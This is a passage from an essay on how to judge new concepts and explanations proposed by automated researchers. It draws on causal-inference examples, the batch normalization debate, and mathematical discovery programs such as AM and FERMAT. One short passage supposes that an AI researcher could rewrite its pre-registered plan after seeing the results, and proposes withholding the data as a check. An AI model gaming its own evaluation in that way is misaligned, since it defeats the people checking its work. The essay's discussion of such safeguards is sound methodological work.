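Other defenders think the problem is the questionnaire. Jachimowicz, Wihler and colleagues (2018) argue in *Why grit requires perseverance and passion to positively predict performance* that researchers have neglected passion. After a meta-analysis of 127 studies, they propose combining the grit scale, which they think captures only perseverance, with a measure of whether people feel as much passion as they want to. They may be right about what grit is. But if the scale never measured passion, the earlier results were not about grit in their sense, and the combined measure needs to be compared with conscientiousness separately.

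### How many cases are enough

The grit researchers had tens of thousands of people to study. Detecting a correlation of 0.18 takes about 240 independent cases for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance threshold. Larger effects need fewer cases, but estimates from small samples are imprecise even when the effect is large. With 16 cell lines, the 95% range for CDO1's correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.31 to 0.89, and that range does not correct for any search through other candidates.

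Someone studying traits of language models may have trouble finding 240 cases. Many models share training data or began as copies of the same model, so 40 models from five developers may provide little more information than five models would. It is safer to fit the prediction on four developers' models and test it on the fifth's, repeating this for each developer. The models should also vary enough. Campbell and Fiske warn that a narrow range of cases lowers correlations, so studying only the most capable models could make a new trait look distinct from capability when it isn't. An automated researcher with enough computing power can train hundreds of small models to get more cases, but a concept that works for those may not work for large ones.

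## Intervening on the concept and trying it on new cases

A score can outperform random substitutes and every existing measure and still have no influence on what it predicts. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. An input *x* determines two quantities separately, *m* = 2*x* + 1 and *y* = 3*x* + 2. Someone who sees only the numbers could propose that *m* produces *y* by the rule *y* = 1.5*m* + 0.5. The rule fits every case. When *x* is 1, for example, *m* is 3 and the rule correctly predicts that *y* is 5. But if we keep *x* at 1 and set *m* to 10, the rule predicts 15.5, while *y* stays at 5.

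Because *x* always moves *m* and *y* together, no amount of observational data would reveal the mistake, but an intervention, in Woodward's sense of changing one variable from outside, reveals it immediately.

"Value stability" could be in the same position as *m*. Suppose some developers' training makes models both answer reworded questions more consistently and stick to their tasks better. The agreement score would then predict which models abandon tasks, but raising it would not make any model less likely to abandon them.

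### How to intervene

For value stability, the judge should ask for three experiments:

1. **Change the supposed cause and hold its rivals fixed.** The author makes 20 copies of a model, trains ten to answer reworded moral questions consistently, and trains the other ten for just as long on reworded geography questions. The two groups should end up with different agreement scores on moral questions but about the same capability, answer length and refusal rate. If value stability matters, the first group will abandon fewer tasks.
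2. **Change the outcome by another route.** The author tells the original model to finish every task no matter what the user says, and it abandons fewer of them. If its agreement score rises as well, the score may be a symptom of persistence instead of a cause.
3. **Change the concept in several ways.** The author raises the agreement score by training, by an instruction to be consistent, and by reducing the randomness in how the model picks words. If all three raise the score by ten points but only the training reduces abandoned tasks, the score itself is not what matters.

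Language models are unusually good subjects for these experiments because a researcher can start from identical copies, which no doctor can do with patients. But training adjusts a huge number of weights at once, so the researcher has to check what else changed, and also whether the score moved enough to test the concept. If training raised agreement only from 71% to 72%, we would learn almost nothing from finding no effect on abandoned tasks.

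### The total cholesterol example

The third experiment is especially important for scores that add up or average several quantities, like the composite of ten proteins that Kosmos proposed. Spirtes and Scheines show why in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, using an invented population in which total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

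| HDL | LDL | Total | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

For someone with low HDL and low LDL, raising total cholesterol to medium cuts their risk from 40% to 10% if the HDL rises, but doubles it to 80% if the LDL rises. Raising the total to medium therefore has no single effect on risk.

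This would not show up in ordinary data. In the invented population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so about 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, compared with 40% of people with a low total. An observer comparing the two groups would probably advise people to keep their total down, which is bad advice for anyone whose total would have risen because of HDL.

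A randomized trial could also mislead people. If the drug in the trial raised HDL, the trial would seem to show that higher total cholesterol protects the heart, and Spirtes and Scheines point out that no one could tell from the results that they depended on the drug. A drug that raised HDL in half the patients and LDL in the other half would give an average risk of 45%, which looks like a small effect.

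"Raise the total" is an incomplete instruction. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) makes this point with an example that includes a third kind of cholesterol, VLDL. If a patient has 50 units of HDL, 120 of LDL and 30 of VLDL, the total is 200. Raising it to 240 requires changing at least one of the three, so the experimenter has to say which will change. Otherwise, Spirtes and Scheines think the honest answer is either the whole range, here 10% or 80%, or "can't tell".

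Some totals are good causes. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 10% with a low total, 30% with a medium one and 80% with a high one, whichever component is responsible. Raising the total to medium then has the same effect on heart disease whether LDL or HDL is raised. The effect on other outcomes can still be ambiguous. The example includes another disease that only HDL causes, so raising the total through LDL does nothing to that disease. A judge therefore has to repeat the check for each outcome the concept is meant to explain.

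(The medicine here is only an illustration. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, could still describe HDL's protective role as the scientific consensus, but many researchers now doubt that HDL itself protects the heart, partly because drugs that raise it have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks.)

An automated researcher could easily build a concept with the same fault. Suppose it defines a model's "caution" as the average of how often the model uses words like "perhaps" and how often it declines dangerous requests. Training the model to say "perhaps" would raise its caution score without making it safer. The judge should ask the researcher to raise each component separately, moving the average by the same amount each time, and compare the effects.

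### Internal covariate shift

Batch normalization, the training technique whose explanation Lipton and Steinhardt criticized, is a well-documented case of a method that worked even though the concept offered to explain it failed. A neural network processes its input in layers, and training changes all the layers together, so the signals reaching a later layer keep changing. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, called this internal covariate shift and argued that it slows training because each layer has to keep readjusting.

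Batch normalization takes each internal signal, subtracts its average over the current batch of training examples, and divides by its standard deviation. If a signal has the values 2, 4 and 6 on three examples, they become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If an earlier layer then doubles the signal to 4, 8 and 12, the normalized values do not change. The network also learns a scale and an offset for each signal, so it can undo the normalization where that helps.

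With batch normalization, one image classifier reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. The shift explanation predicts faster training, but batch normalization does other things too. Ioffe and Szegedy themselves noted that it makes the gradients, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, less dependent on the scale of those weights. Training speed can't show which effect is responsible.

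By 2018 the paper that introduced batch normalization had more than 6,000 citations. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, found little concrete evidence for its explanation that the method works by reducing internal covariate shift. To test this, they trained one image classifier without batch normalization, one with it, and one with it plus random noise added immediately after each normalization step. They changed the average and spread of the noise at every training step to give the third network severe internal covariate shift.

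The network with noisy batch normalization trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the plain network, even though its signals were less stable than the plain network's. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all, so the noise was strong enough to matter.

The experiment shows that batch normalization can provide nearly all of its benefit while the shift is large. It doesn't show that shift is harmless in every network, since the plain one clearly performed badly with the noise. The next normalization step probably removes part of the added shift, as a defender of the original explanation could reply, but the layer in between still receives the unstable inputs that Ioffe and Szegedy had said were the problem.

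Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether batch normalization reduces the shift, and had to devise their own measure of it. They computed the gradient for a layer, updated all the earlier layers, and computed the gradient again. The larger the difference, the more the earlier layers had disrupted the later one. Networks with batch normalization often had more shift than networks without it. A simplified 25-layer network had almost no shift without batch normalization. Adding it made the two gradients nearly unrelated, yet the network trained far better.

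They then tried other ways of normalizing the signals. With these, the distributions shifted more than in a plain network, but training still improved about as much as it did with batch normalization.

#### What replaced it

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization works by making the loss landscape smoother. The loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and in a smooth landscape it changes gradually as the weights change, so the algorithm can safely take bigger steps. They found that early in training, gradients were nearly a hundred times more predictable with batch normalization than without it, and that the other kinds of normalization had a similar effect. They also proved some supporting results for a simplified setting.

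This explanation has more evidence behind it, but it has not passed all three experiments either. Every method compared was a form of normalization, so smoothness and normalization changed together. A stronger test would smooth the landscape another way, or normalize the signals without smoothing it. A later paper, *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021), cites a finding that the extra smoothness appears only at higher learning rates (larger training steps). It also reports several networks that had sharp landscapes and unstable training early on despite batch normalization.

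#### How the old explanation survived

A vague concept is hard to falsify, as *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) notes of internal covariate shift. The paper argues that batch normalization's success can be explained without the shift, but does not deny that the shift exists. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that the original explanation, which relied on the shift, does not seem valid. It adds, fairly, that machine learning papers make thousands of equally vague claims every year.

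Other authors still teach the original explanation. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents internal covariate shift as the problem that batch normalization solves, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says that without the technique, later layers are chasing a moving target. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) cites the 2018 experiments as evidence of additional benefits, although Santurkar and colleagues presented them as evidence against the original explanation. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the two explanations complementary but says smoothing is easier to test directly.

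In July 2025, the batch normalization paper won the Test of Time Award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It deserved the award because the method has been very useful. According to the blog post *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), Ioffe spent part of the award talk, *Batch Normalization: the right, the wrong, and the unexpected* (2025), reviewing later research for and against the proposed reasons for the method's success.

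Believing the wrong explanation did little harm to engineers who only wanted faster training, but it could have done a lot of harm to researchers who wanted to invent a better method. They would have tried to stabilize the signals and might have rejected alternatives that work just as well. Automated researchers are currently best at improving scores that a program can check, so we should expect many more working methods with doubtful explanations. The improvement is evidence that the method works, but to support the explanation, someone has to change the named mechanism separately.

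### Causal abstraction

A concept like value stability summarizes a system with billions of parts. Causal abstraction is a standard for deciding when a summary of that kind gives correct answers about causes. Rubenstein and colleagues state one version of it. Let *X* be the state of the detailed system and *Y* the state of the high-level model. Let τ be the rule that turns a detailed state into a summary, and let ω match each intervention *i* on the details with an intervention on the high-level model. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the detailed system if, for every intervention on an agreed list,

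τ(*X* after *i*) = *Y* after ω(*i*)

Intervening and then summarizing must give the same result as summarizing and then intervening. If the outcome depends on chance, both orders must give the same probability distribution over results.

This works for heating a gas. We could change the motion of every molecule and then compute the temperature and pressure, or we could apply the gas law to the higher temperature. The answers agree, so it is safe to reason about temperature directly. It fails for total cholesterol in Spirtes and Scheines's first example. Raising HDL and raising LDL can both set the total to medium, but raising HDL leads to a risk of 10% and raising LDL to a risk of 80%, and the high-level model has only one risk for a medium total.

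The condition applies to a list of interventions, so an author who claims that a concept is a good abstraction should say what is on the list. A concept could work for changes to a model's instructions but fail for changes to its weights.

### A benchmark of broken explanations

In July 2026, Méloux and colleagues tested whether existing metrics can distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They assembled ten simulated systems with well-understood explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, an old computer processor and a small neural network compiled from a known program. They also made broken versions of the explanations. In one, the explanation of an adding circuit has an internal step backwards but corrects for it later, so the final sum is still right.

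They tried more than thirty metrics. Some measured how closely the explanation's outputs matched the system's, and others measured how similarly the two responded to changes in input. A third set of metrics tested whether the explanation's variables could be read from the system's internal state, which is a common way to look for concepts inside neural networks. For the causal metrics, they changed something inside the system and checked whether the explanation predicted the result.

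Six extra experiments contained faults that are invisible in ordinary data or appear only under particular interventions. None of the non-causal metrics caught them consistently, and the causal ones varied:

| What is wrong with the explanation | Interchange test | CAE, ignored parts untouched | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects how many prey survive | Missed | Missed | Caught |
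| It ignores two parts that form a backup route to the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| It gets a middle step wrong and compensates afterwards | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| It treats a side effect as a cause, like *m* in the opening example | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| It is wrong only about states that normal inputs never produce | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| It treats a real cause as a side effect | Missed | Caught | Caught |

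The interchange test, a popular method for neural networks, copies part of the internal state from one run into another and checks only the final output. Causal abstraction error (CAE), a metric proposed by Méloux and colleagues, averages the difference between the two sides of the equation above over many random interventions. The full version also scrambles the parts of the system that are irrelevant according to the explanation, and counts any change in the result as an error.

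That last check is the easiest part to reuse. If an author says that a model's caution comes from one small group of internal signals, the judge should ask what happens when someone disturbs the other signals. In the backup-route experiment, the output turns on if the main route is active or if exactly one of two supposedly irrelevant parts is on, so an experimenter who never changes those two parts won't find the second route.

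About 30 random interventions were enough to catch most of the faults, but rare faults take more. If an explanation is wrong in 1% of cases, a 95% chance of including at least one of those cases requires about 300 random interventions.

The same team made the metric and the benchmark, so the metric's good results are not surprising. Most of the ten systems had no ignored parts to scramble, so the evidence for that check comes mainly from the extra experiments. The only neural network was tiny, and its correct explanation was known in advance. Méloux and colleagues warn that someone could pass the test by choosing a sufficiently convoluted summary rule. CAE can show that an explanation is wrong about interventions, but the judge still has to decide whether an explanation that passes is simple enough to be worth having.

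The result for the other metrics is more convincing, because a few counterexamples are enough to show that a metric can miss a broken explanation. Showing that a concept fits the data, or that a program can detect it inside a network, does not show that the concept causes anything.

### Trying the concept on new cases

An experiment on one model shows what happens in that model. To find out whether the concept applies more widely, the author should write down a prediction and then collect new data. For value stability, the plan might look like this:

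- **Models:** 60 models from developers whose models played no part in the earlier work.
- **Questions:** 100 new moral questions by someone who has not seen the originals, with free-text answers instead of yes or no.
- **Outcome:** how often each model abandons a new set of tasks when users push it to.
- **Prediction:** a correlation of about −0.5 between agreement and abandoned tasks.
- **Failure:** any correlation weaker than −0.2, or in the wrong direction.

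The author can check in advance whether such a plan is fair. With 60 independent models, if the true correlation were −0.5, the measured correlation would be weaker than −0.2 less than 1% of the time, so a good concept would rarely fail. If the true correlation were zero, the concept would still pass about 6% of the time. Both risks would be higher if many of the models were related.

Without the last line of the plan, almost any result can look like support. An author who finds a correlation of −0.1 can call it "in the predicted direction", and one who finds no correlation can say that the new questions weren't really about values. It is better to decide beforehand what counts as a question about values.

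The plan changes the models, the questions and the form of the answers at once, so a success would be impressive but a failure would be hard to interpret. After a failure, the author should change one thing at a time. If the prediction holds for new models with the old questions but not for the old models with new questions, the score probably depends on something specific to the original questions.

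A concept can fail in some new cases and still be useful. The ideal gas law works well for thin gases and breaks down when the gas is dense or very cold, conditions that Méloux and colleagues use as some of their broken cases. Physicists still use the law because they know roughly where it stops working. After a failure, an author may likewise narrow a concept to the cases where it works, but the narrower version was fitted to the old results, so it needs a new test.

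An automated researcher calls for extra precautions because it may have been trained on published data and can rewrite a plan seconds after looking at the results. Someone else should therefore keep the new data and release it only after the system has submitted a plan it can no longer edit.

### When nobody can intervene

When the only data are records of past behavior, or a company does not let outsiders change its model's weights, the author can look for changes that others made for unrelated reasons, such as an update that made a model more consistent on reworded questions. Such an update usually changes other things too, so several different updates are much better evidence than one. The author can also experiment on smaller open models, but then has to argue that the result carries over to the closed model.

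Statistical methods can sometimes recover causes from records alone, but they need assumptions. *Introduction to Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2010) describes the progress of the previous 30 years as partial solutions. Spirtes and Scheines note that when there are only two variables and they may share an unmeasured cause, an observed correlation puts no limit on the size of the effect, even if the relationship is linear. The true effect could be zero or have the opposite sign.

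Recording more variables helps a researcher test whether total cholesterol is all that matters for heart disease. In the cholesterol example, the disease that HDL causes is a visible sign of high HDL. Suppose a researcher has records of that disease, heart disease and total cholesterol, but has never heard of HDL or LDL. In Spirtes and Scheines's numbers, 36% of people with a medium total and the other disease have heart disease, compared with 77% of people with a medium total who don't have the other disease. If only the total mattered, as in their second version of the example, both figures would be 30%.

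A judge can run the same check on a machine-proposed score by comparing cases with equal scores to see whether any component of the score still predicts the outcome. Suppose hedging words and refused requests both count toward "caution". If models with equal caution scores cause more harm when their caution comes mostly from hedging, averaging the two components loses important information about harm. The check can raise false alarms because a noisy score doesn't capture all the information in its components. It can also miss problems if nobody recorded the right variables.

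If none of this is possible, the author can still publish the concept as a predictor. For example, knowing that models with higher agreement scores abandon fewer tasks may help someone choose between models. But someone who wants to make a model more reliable needs to know what raising the score would do, which is still unknown.

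## Judging new definitions in mathematics

In mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is correct, but that doesn't settle whether the definitions in it were worth making. Other fields tend to mix these two questions. Suppose mathematicians counted 1 as a prime number. A proof checker would accept every correct theorem about this larger set of primes. But the theorem that every whole number above 1 has only one factorization into primes would need an exception, because 6 would equal 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on. Mathematicians exclude 1 because they prefer the theorems that result.

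### AM, a program that proposed concepts

Douglas Lenat's program AM (1976) was an early attempt to automate the choice. It started with 115 elementary concepts, such as sets, and made new ones by specializing, generalizing, inverting and combining them. Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, describe how it decided what to do next. AM kept a list of up to 4,000 tasks, ranked by how interesting they were, and always did the top one. Its 242 rules of thumb, or heuristics, included these:

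- A concept is interesting if there are interesting conjectures about it.
- A concept is more interesting if AM has derived it in more than one way.
- A concept is dull if AM finds few examples after several attempts.
- A combination of two operations is interesting if it has an interesting property that neither of them has.

AM rediscovered prime numbers, added them together, and found that the sums covered the even numbers. This led it to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, Lenat (1977) reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour. Colton and colleagues estimated that it could invent about 170.

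The user had a large influence on AM's ranking. We have seen names mislead readers, and in AM they also raised a concept's score, because the user could mark a concept as interesting at any point by naming it. Of the 43 heuristics for judging concepts, 33 passed on interest from elsewhere, so naming a concept made related concepts more interesting too. If Lenat named division, for example, AM became much more likely to count divisors and then to find the primes, the numbers with exactly two divisors.

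### How much meaning the readers supplied

AM's concept of number shows how much a name can add to a definition. Lenat gave AM a test for whether two lists are equal, and AM loosened it into a test for whether they have the same length. According to *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), another heuristic then searched for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length identical, and found one by replacing every item with the symbol T, so that (dog, cat, hen) became (T, T, T). Lenat renamed the resulting concept from "BAGS-OF-Ts" to "Numbers".

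The name fits fairly well, since joining a bag of two Ts to a bag of three gives a bag of five. But Haase argues that AM had produced only tokens, and that Lenat's naming connected them to the general idea of number. The heuristic never worked again, because it recognized only a few simple changes to lists and could not simplify a bag of identical Ts any further. A reader told that AM had discovered numbers would probably have expected it to go further.

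Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM as an example of AI research with unclear theoretical content, calling its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". According to Colton and colleagues, Ritchie and Hanna also questioned whether Lenat had described the program accurately. Lenat conceded some of the details. Several rules in his published list, for example, could be one large piece of code in the program, which had about 150 rules by that count. A judge cannot tell why AM ranked a concept highly from a list of rules that does not match its code.

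Lenat himself gave the heuristics less credit for AM's success. *EURISKO* describes AM as editing short programs in the language LISP, each of which tested whether something was an example of a concept. LISP is so closely related to mathematics that a small edit to a useful definition often gave another useful definition. When Lenat made the same kinds of edits to heuristics, which have no such relationship to LISP, the results were almost always useless.

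Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, ask "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that AI systems discover. In AM's case, some of the meaning came from the people who designed LISP and some from readers who already knew what numbers were. A useful check on an automated researcher's concepts is therefore to see whether the same method still works in a less convenient notation.

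### Six measures of interestingness

Colton and colleagues compared AM with four later programs and found six measures of interestingness among them. The examples in the table come from AM and three of the others. GT and Graffiti worked mainly on graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, and HR worked on algebra, graphs and number theory.

| Measure | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Do the known cases agree with the conjecture? | Graffiti drops a conjecture if any graph in its database contradicts it |
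| Novelty | Does it add to what the program already has? | Graffiti keeps a new bound only if it is tighter than all earlier ones for at least one graph |
| Surprisingness | Is it unexpected? | HR gives a higher score to an equivalence between two concepts with little shared history |
| Applicability | How many known cases does it cover? | GT drops a concept if it can generate only a few examples |
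| Comprehensibility | How simple is it? | HR prefers concepts built from few earlier ones |
| Utility | Does it do what the user asked for? | AM concentrated on concepts that the user had named |

The same measurement can count for or against a concept. One program might discard "even prime" because 2 is its only example, while another might keep it because "2 is the only even prime" is a good conjecture.

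In mathematics, it is sometimes possible to prove that a new concept is an old one relabeled. When HR finds that two concepts have the same examples, it uses a theorem prover to check whether they are equivalent, and if they are, it keeps the simpler definition. However, an equivalence can also be a discovery. GT conjectured that a graph is a tree if and only if it is connected and has no cycles, which links properties that a program could easily have defined separately. A judge can look at how much work the proof takes. If substituting one definition into the other is enough, the author has probably just renamed an existing concept.

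Graffiti had the most success with mathematicians, who wrote more than 60 papers investigating its conjectures. But it invented almost no concepts. Its user supplied well-known properties of graphs, and the program only added them together and compared the sums. Its success is good evidence that a machine can find interesting statements about concepts people already value, which is easier than finding the concepts.

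### FERMAT: learning the measure

The older programs used measures that people wrote by hand. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, had a language model write the measures instead. They built an environment called FERMAT, in which a program starts with a few definitions and applies rules to make more. For example, one rule turns "*x* × *z* = *y*" into "there is some *z* for which *x* × *z* = *y*", which means that *x* divides *y*. FERMAT has nine rules for making definitions, four for making conjectures, and a theorem prover to test the conjectures.

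An interestingness measure in FERMAT is a short piece of code that scores each concept, and the scores determine which concepts the system develops. GPT-4o-mini wrote candidate measures. Over 64 rounds, the system tested them, kept those that did well, and prompted the model for variations. In one version, EvoAbstract, the model picked out useful pieces of code every eight rounds so that later measures could reuse them. FunSearch is the version without this step.

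A measure earned one point whenever it led to an item on a list of known mathematics. The list for number theory had 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a textbook, and there was a list of 67 for a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements. Here are the average points per 60-second run:

| Measure | Number theory, from zero, "next number" and equality | Number theory, from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
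|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Simplicity (best hand-written measure) | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Best of 64 measures by GPT-4o, without feedback | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Searches that started from arithmetic found more than twice as many known items with the learned measures as with the best hand-written one. Reusing code made no clear difference. EvoAbstract's small lead in the middle column comes from four searches whose results varied widely (a standard deviation of 10.5), and it did worse than FunSearch in the other two columns.

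Even the best result covers only 13% of the textbook list. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their best measures could still score dull concepts such as equality too highly, and this filled the theory with redundant statements. Runs that reached prime numbers had usually accumulated too much else to do much with them.

FERMAT is also poor evidence about new concepts, because a run that invented something better than anything in the textbook would have earned zero reward for it. The measures were selected for recovering definitions that people had already chosen, and they were graded on the same list. A harder test would be to take a measure that did well in number theory and try it unchanged in another field.

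### Compression as a score

Compression gives a way to score a definition without a list of right answers. The idea is to prefer the theory *T* that makes this total as small as possible:

*L*(*T*) + *L*(*D* | *T*)

*L*(*T*) is the length of the theory, including its definitions, and *L*(*D* | *T*) is the length of the data when we write it using the theory.

Suppose an expression has 20 symbols and we replace it with one new symbol. The definition costs 21 symbols, for the expression and its new name. If we use the expression only once, the total rises from 20 symbols to 22. If we use it twice, the total falls from 40 to 23, and with ten uses it falls from 200 to 31. In general, a one-symbol name for an expression of *k* symbols that we use *n* times saves

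(*n* − 1)(*k* − 1) − 2

symbols. A 20-symbol expression pays off from the second use, but a two-symbol expression only from the fourth.

The savings grow much faster when definitions build on each other. If each of ten definitions consists of ten copies of the previous one, they take up 110 symbols in total, but the last one stands for ten billion. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, argue that such nesting distinguishes the mathematics that people value from the vast number of other valid deductions. They tested the idea on Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. The written length of entries was about the same at every level of nesting, but their length with every definition expanded into basic symbols grew exponentially with the level. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) recommends that AI systems exploring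 mathematics look for areas that compress well, because these are the most likely to be fruitful and explainable.

AI-written proofs seem to contain a lot of repetition that could be removed. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measures how much of the repetition in a proof its author has removed by stating a repeated step once and reusing it. Mathlib achieves 73% of the available compression, and human research code achieves 61%. The AI-written proofs had two to four times as much compression available as Mathlib's, though for OpenAI's proofs the ratio fell to 1.5 when neither set of proofs used automated proof tools. The measure counts only repetition, so it doesn't reflect the benefit of stating a step separately to make the argument easier to follow.

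### A shorter text with the same information

Relabeling a metric can also shorten a paper. "Share of reworded questions that the model answers the same way as the original" is 14 words long, and "value stability" is two. If a paper uses the phrase 30 times, the new name cuts 420 words to 76, including the definition. But the new name doesn't change how well the metric encodes the data.

To see this, suppose we have 1,000 records of whether a model abandoned a task, and half of them say yes. Without any theory, each record takes one bit, for a total of 1,000. Now suppose that models with low agreement scores abandon 70% of their tasks, models with high scores abandon 30%, and each group supplies half the records. A record then takes

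−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

and all of them take about 881. Calling the score "value stability" leaves the figure at 881. A different concept that separated the models into groups with rates of 80% and 20% would bring it down to about 722, and that would be a real improvement. Before comparing two theories by length, a judge should therefore give the old metric a name as short as the new one's. G0034 would do.

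Abbreviation matters more in pure mathematics. We can prove the same things without an ordinary definition by writing out what it stands for, so a definition is useful largely because it makes statements and proofs shorter or clearer. The data here are the theorems and their proofs. But an author can easily tailor a definition to one proof, so it matters most whether the definition shortens proofs that the author didn't use to choose it.

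### Definitions and their later use

Those proofs may not exist yet when someone proposes the definition. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) shows how much this matters, using the lists of main theorems and definitions that Mathlib's contributors often put at the top of a file. These lists include 2,735 of the 43,306 definitions written by humans. Gangloff tried to predict what is on the lists using three kinds of evidence: features available immediately, such as length and novelty; how much later work used the item; and an AI judge's ratings.

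The table shows how often each predictor ranks a listed item above an unlisted one. Guessing would get 50%.

| Predictor | Main theorems | Main definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Features available immediately | 78.3% | 60.9% |
| Later use | 58.1% | 67.7% |
| AI judge | 75.9% | 54.9% |

For theorems, later use did not improve predictions beyond the features available when the proof was finished. A long proof that rests on a deep chain of earlier results is already a good sign at that point. For definitions, later use was the best predictor, and the judge performed close to chance. A check of Mathlib's history found that a definition's form did not indicate how much people would use it.

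Even 67.7% is far from reliable, and a contributor may list a definition only because the file is about it. The judge was an open model from 2024, so newer models may do better. Still, Gangloff's suggestion that an AI system keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use seems right. It is also close to Carnap's idea of fruitfulness.

### Solved problems and understanding

Progress on theorems has been much faster. In 2026, AI systems settled several major conjectures. Gangloff mentions an internal OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's Claude also wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Gangloff points out that people had set the goals and most of the concepts of such projects in advance.

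In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected to how AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026), they accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding and that the race to do so harms the field.

Solving a famous problem is a useful proxy for understanding when it requires developing new ideas that help elsewhere. Colton and colleagues remark that Fermat's Last Theorem could have ended up in the appendix of a textbook if it had been easy to prove. If a machine can find a proof without developing such ideas, or without anyone learning from them, the number of solved problems is a weaker measure of understanding.

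Other mathematicians had already made similar arguments. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, called in June for action on the challenges that AI poses to mathematical research. Harris (2026), who co-wrote the declaration, writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding and that company publicity distorts this. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) goes further and calls what machines produce the "residue" of mathematical work rather than its product.

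There are good reasons to value the results anyway. Gangloff notes that scientists value mathematics for what it lets them model, compute or predict, and an engineer can rely on a correct bound without understanding its proof. Results can also lead to understanding later. Mathematicians checked and understood the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, and nobody now needs to spend a career trying to prove the conjecture.

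If an AI system introduces a new definition in a proof, the proof's correctness shows only that the definition didn't introduce an error. To find out whether the definition is useful, a judge can ask how much longer the proof gets when someone replaces the new term with its full definition, and whether the definition shortens anyone else's proofs.

Few machine-made definitions are old enough for us to answer the second question. The best known come from HR, which identified 14 interesting number sequences that were missing from the standard encyclopedia of integer sequences. One is the sequence of "refactorable" numbers, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by six. Human mathematicians had already defined these numbers in 1990. Since HR's work, mathematicians have written papers about them, so in that sense they adopted the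 definition. But the numbers remain mostly a recreational topic, and nobody seems to have used them to make a different problem easier.

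## Who should judge: experts, peer reviewers and AI judges

Mathematicians could wait decades to see whether anyone found a use for HR's definitions, but someone who has to decide this month whether to build on a new concept will usually rely on a peer reviewer, an expert or an AI judge (a language model that rates research). All of them make mistakes. For example, psychologists have found that people are more satisfied with an explanation when it contains a name, which bears directly on relabeling.

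### The effect of a name

In *The explanatory effect of a label*, Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) had 160 American adults each read a short story about odd behavior. In one story, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokes that he should have it. Half the readers learned that Randy has a tendency to copy other people and obey commands. The other half learned that he has "Depathapy", a tendency to copy other people and obey commands.

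The researchers had invented the name, so it added no information to the explanation. But readers rated their satisfaction with the explanation at an average of 4.40 out of 7 when it included the name and 3.40 when it did not. The difference is about half a standard deviation, and the name accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings. Readers who saw the name also blamed the person less (4.55 against 5.40) and thought it more likely that others with the same tendency would behave the same way (5.31 against 4.29). These extra beliefs are surplus meaning produced by the made-up name.

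Two more experiments, also with 160 people each, changed the wording to find out why. When Randy had "a condition that is defined by" the tendency, the name still helped (4.39 against 3.58). When he had a condition that *causes* the tendency, the name no longer made a significant difference. Giffin and colleagues conclude that people take a name as a sign of a hidden cause, so the name adds little once the text says there is one.

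Among the explanations with no name, replacing "is defined by" with "causes" also raised satisfaction, by 0.41 standard deviations, even though no evidence supported the causal claim. A judge should therefore be as wary of an unsupported "causes" or "drives" in a paper as of a new noun.

*The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (2022) repeated the first experiment with 314 Russian participants. The name again made explanations more satisfying, though it accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Unlike in Giffin and colleagues' experiment, it did not make people more likely to believe in a common cause. So the effect seems real, but the reason is less certain. The replication suggests that a medical-sounding name makes people think of illness and apply what they know about illnesses. "Value stability" could work similarly by making readers think of people with firm principles.

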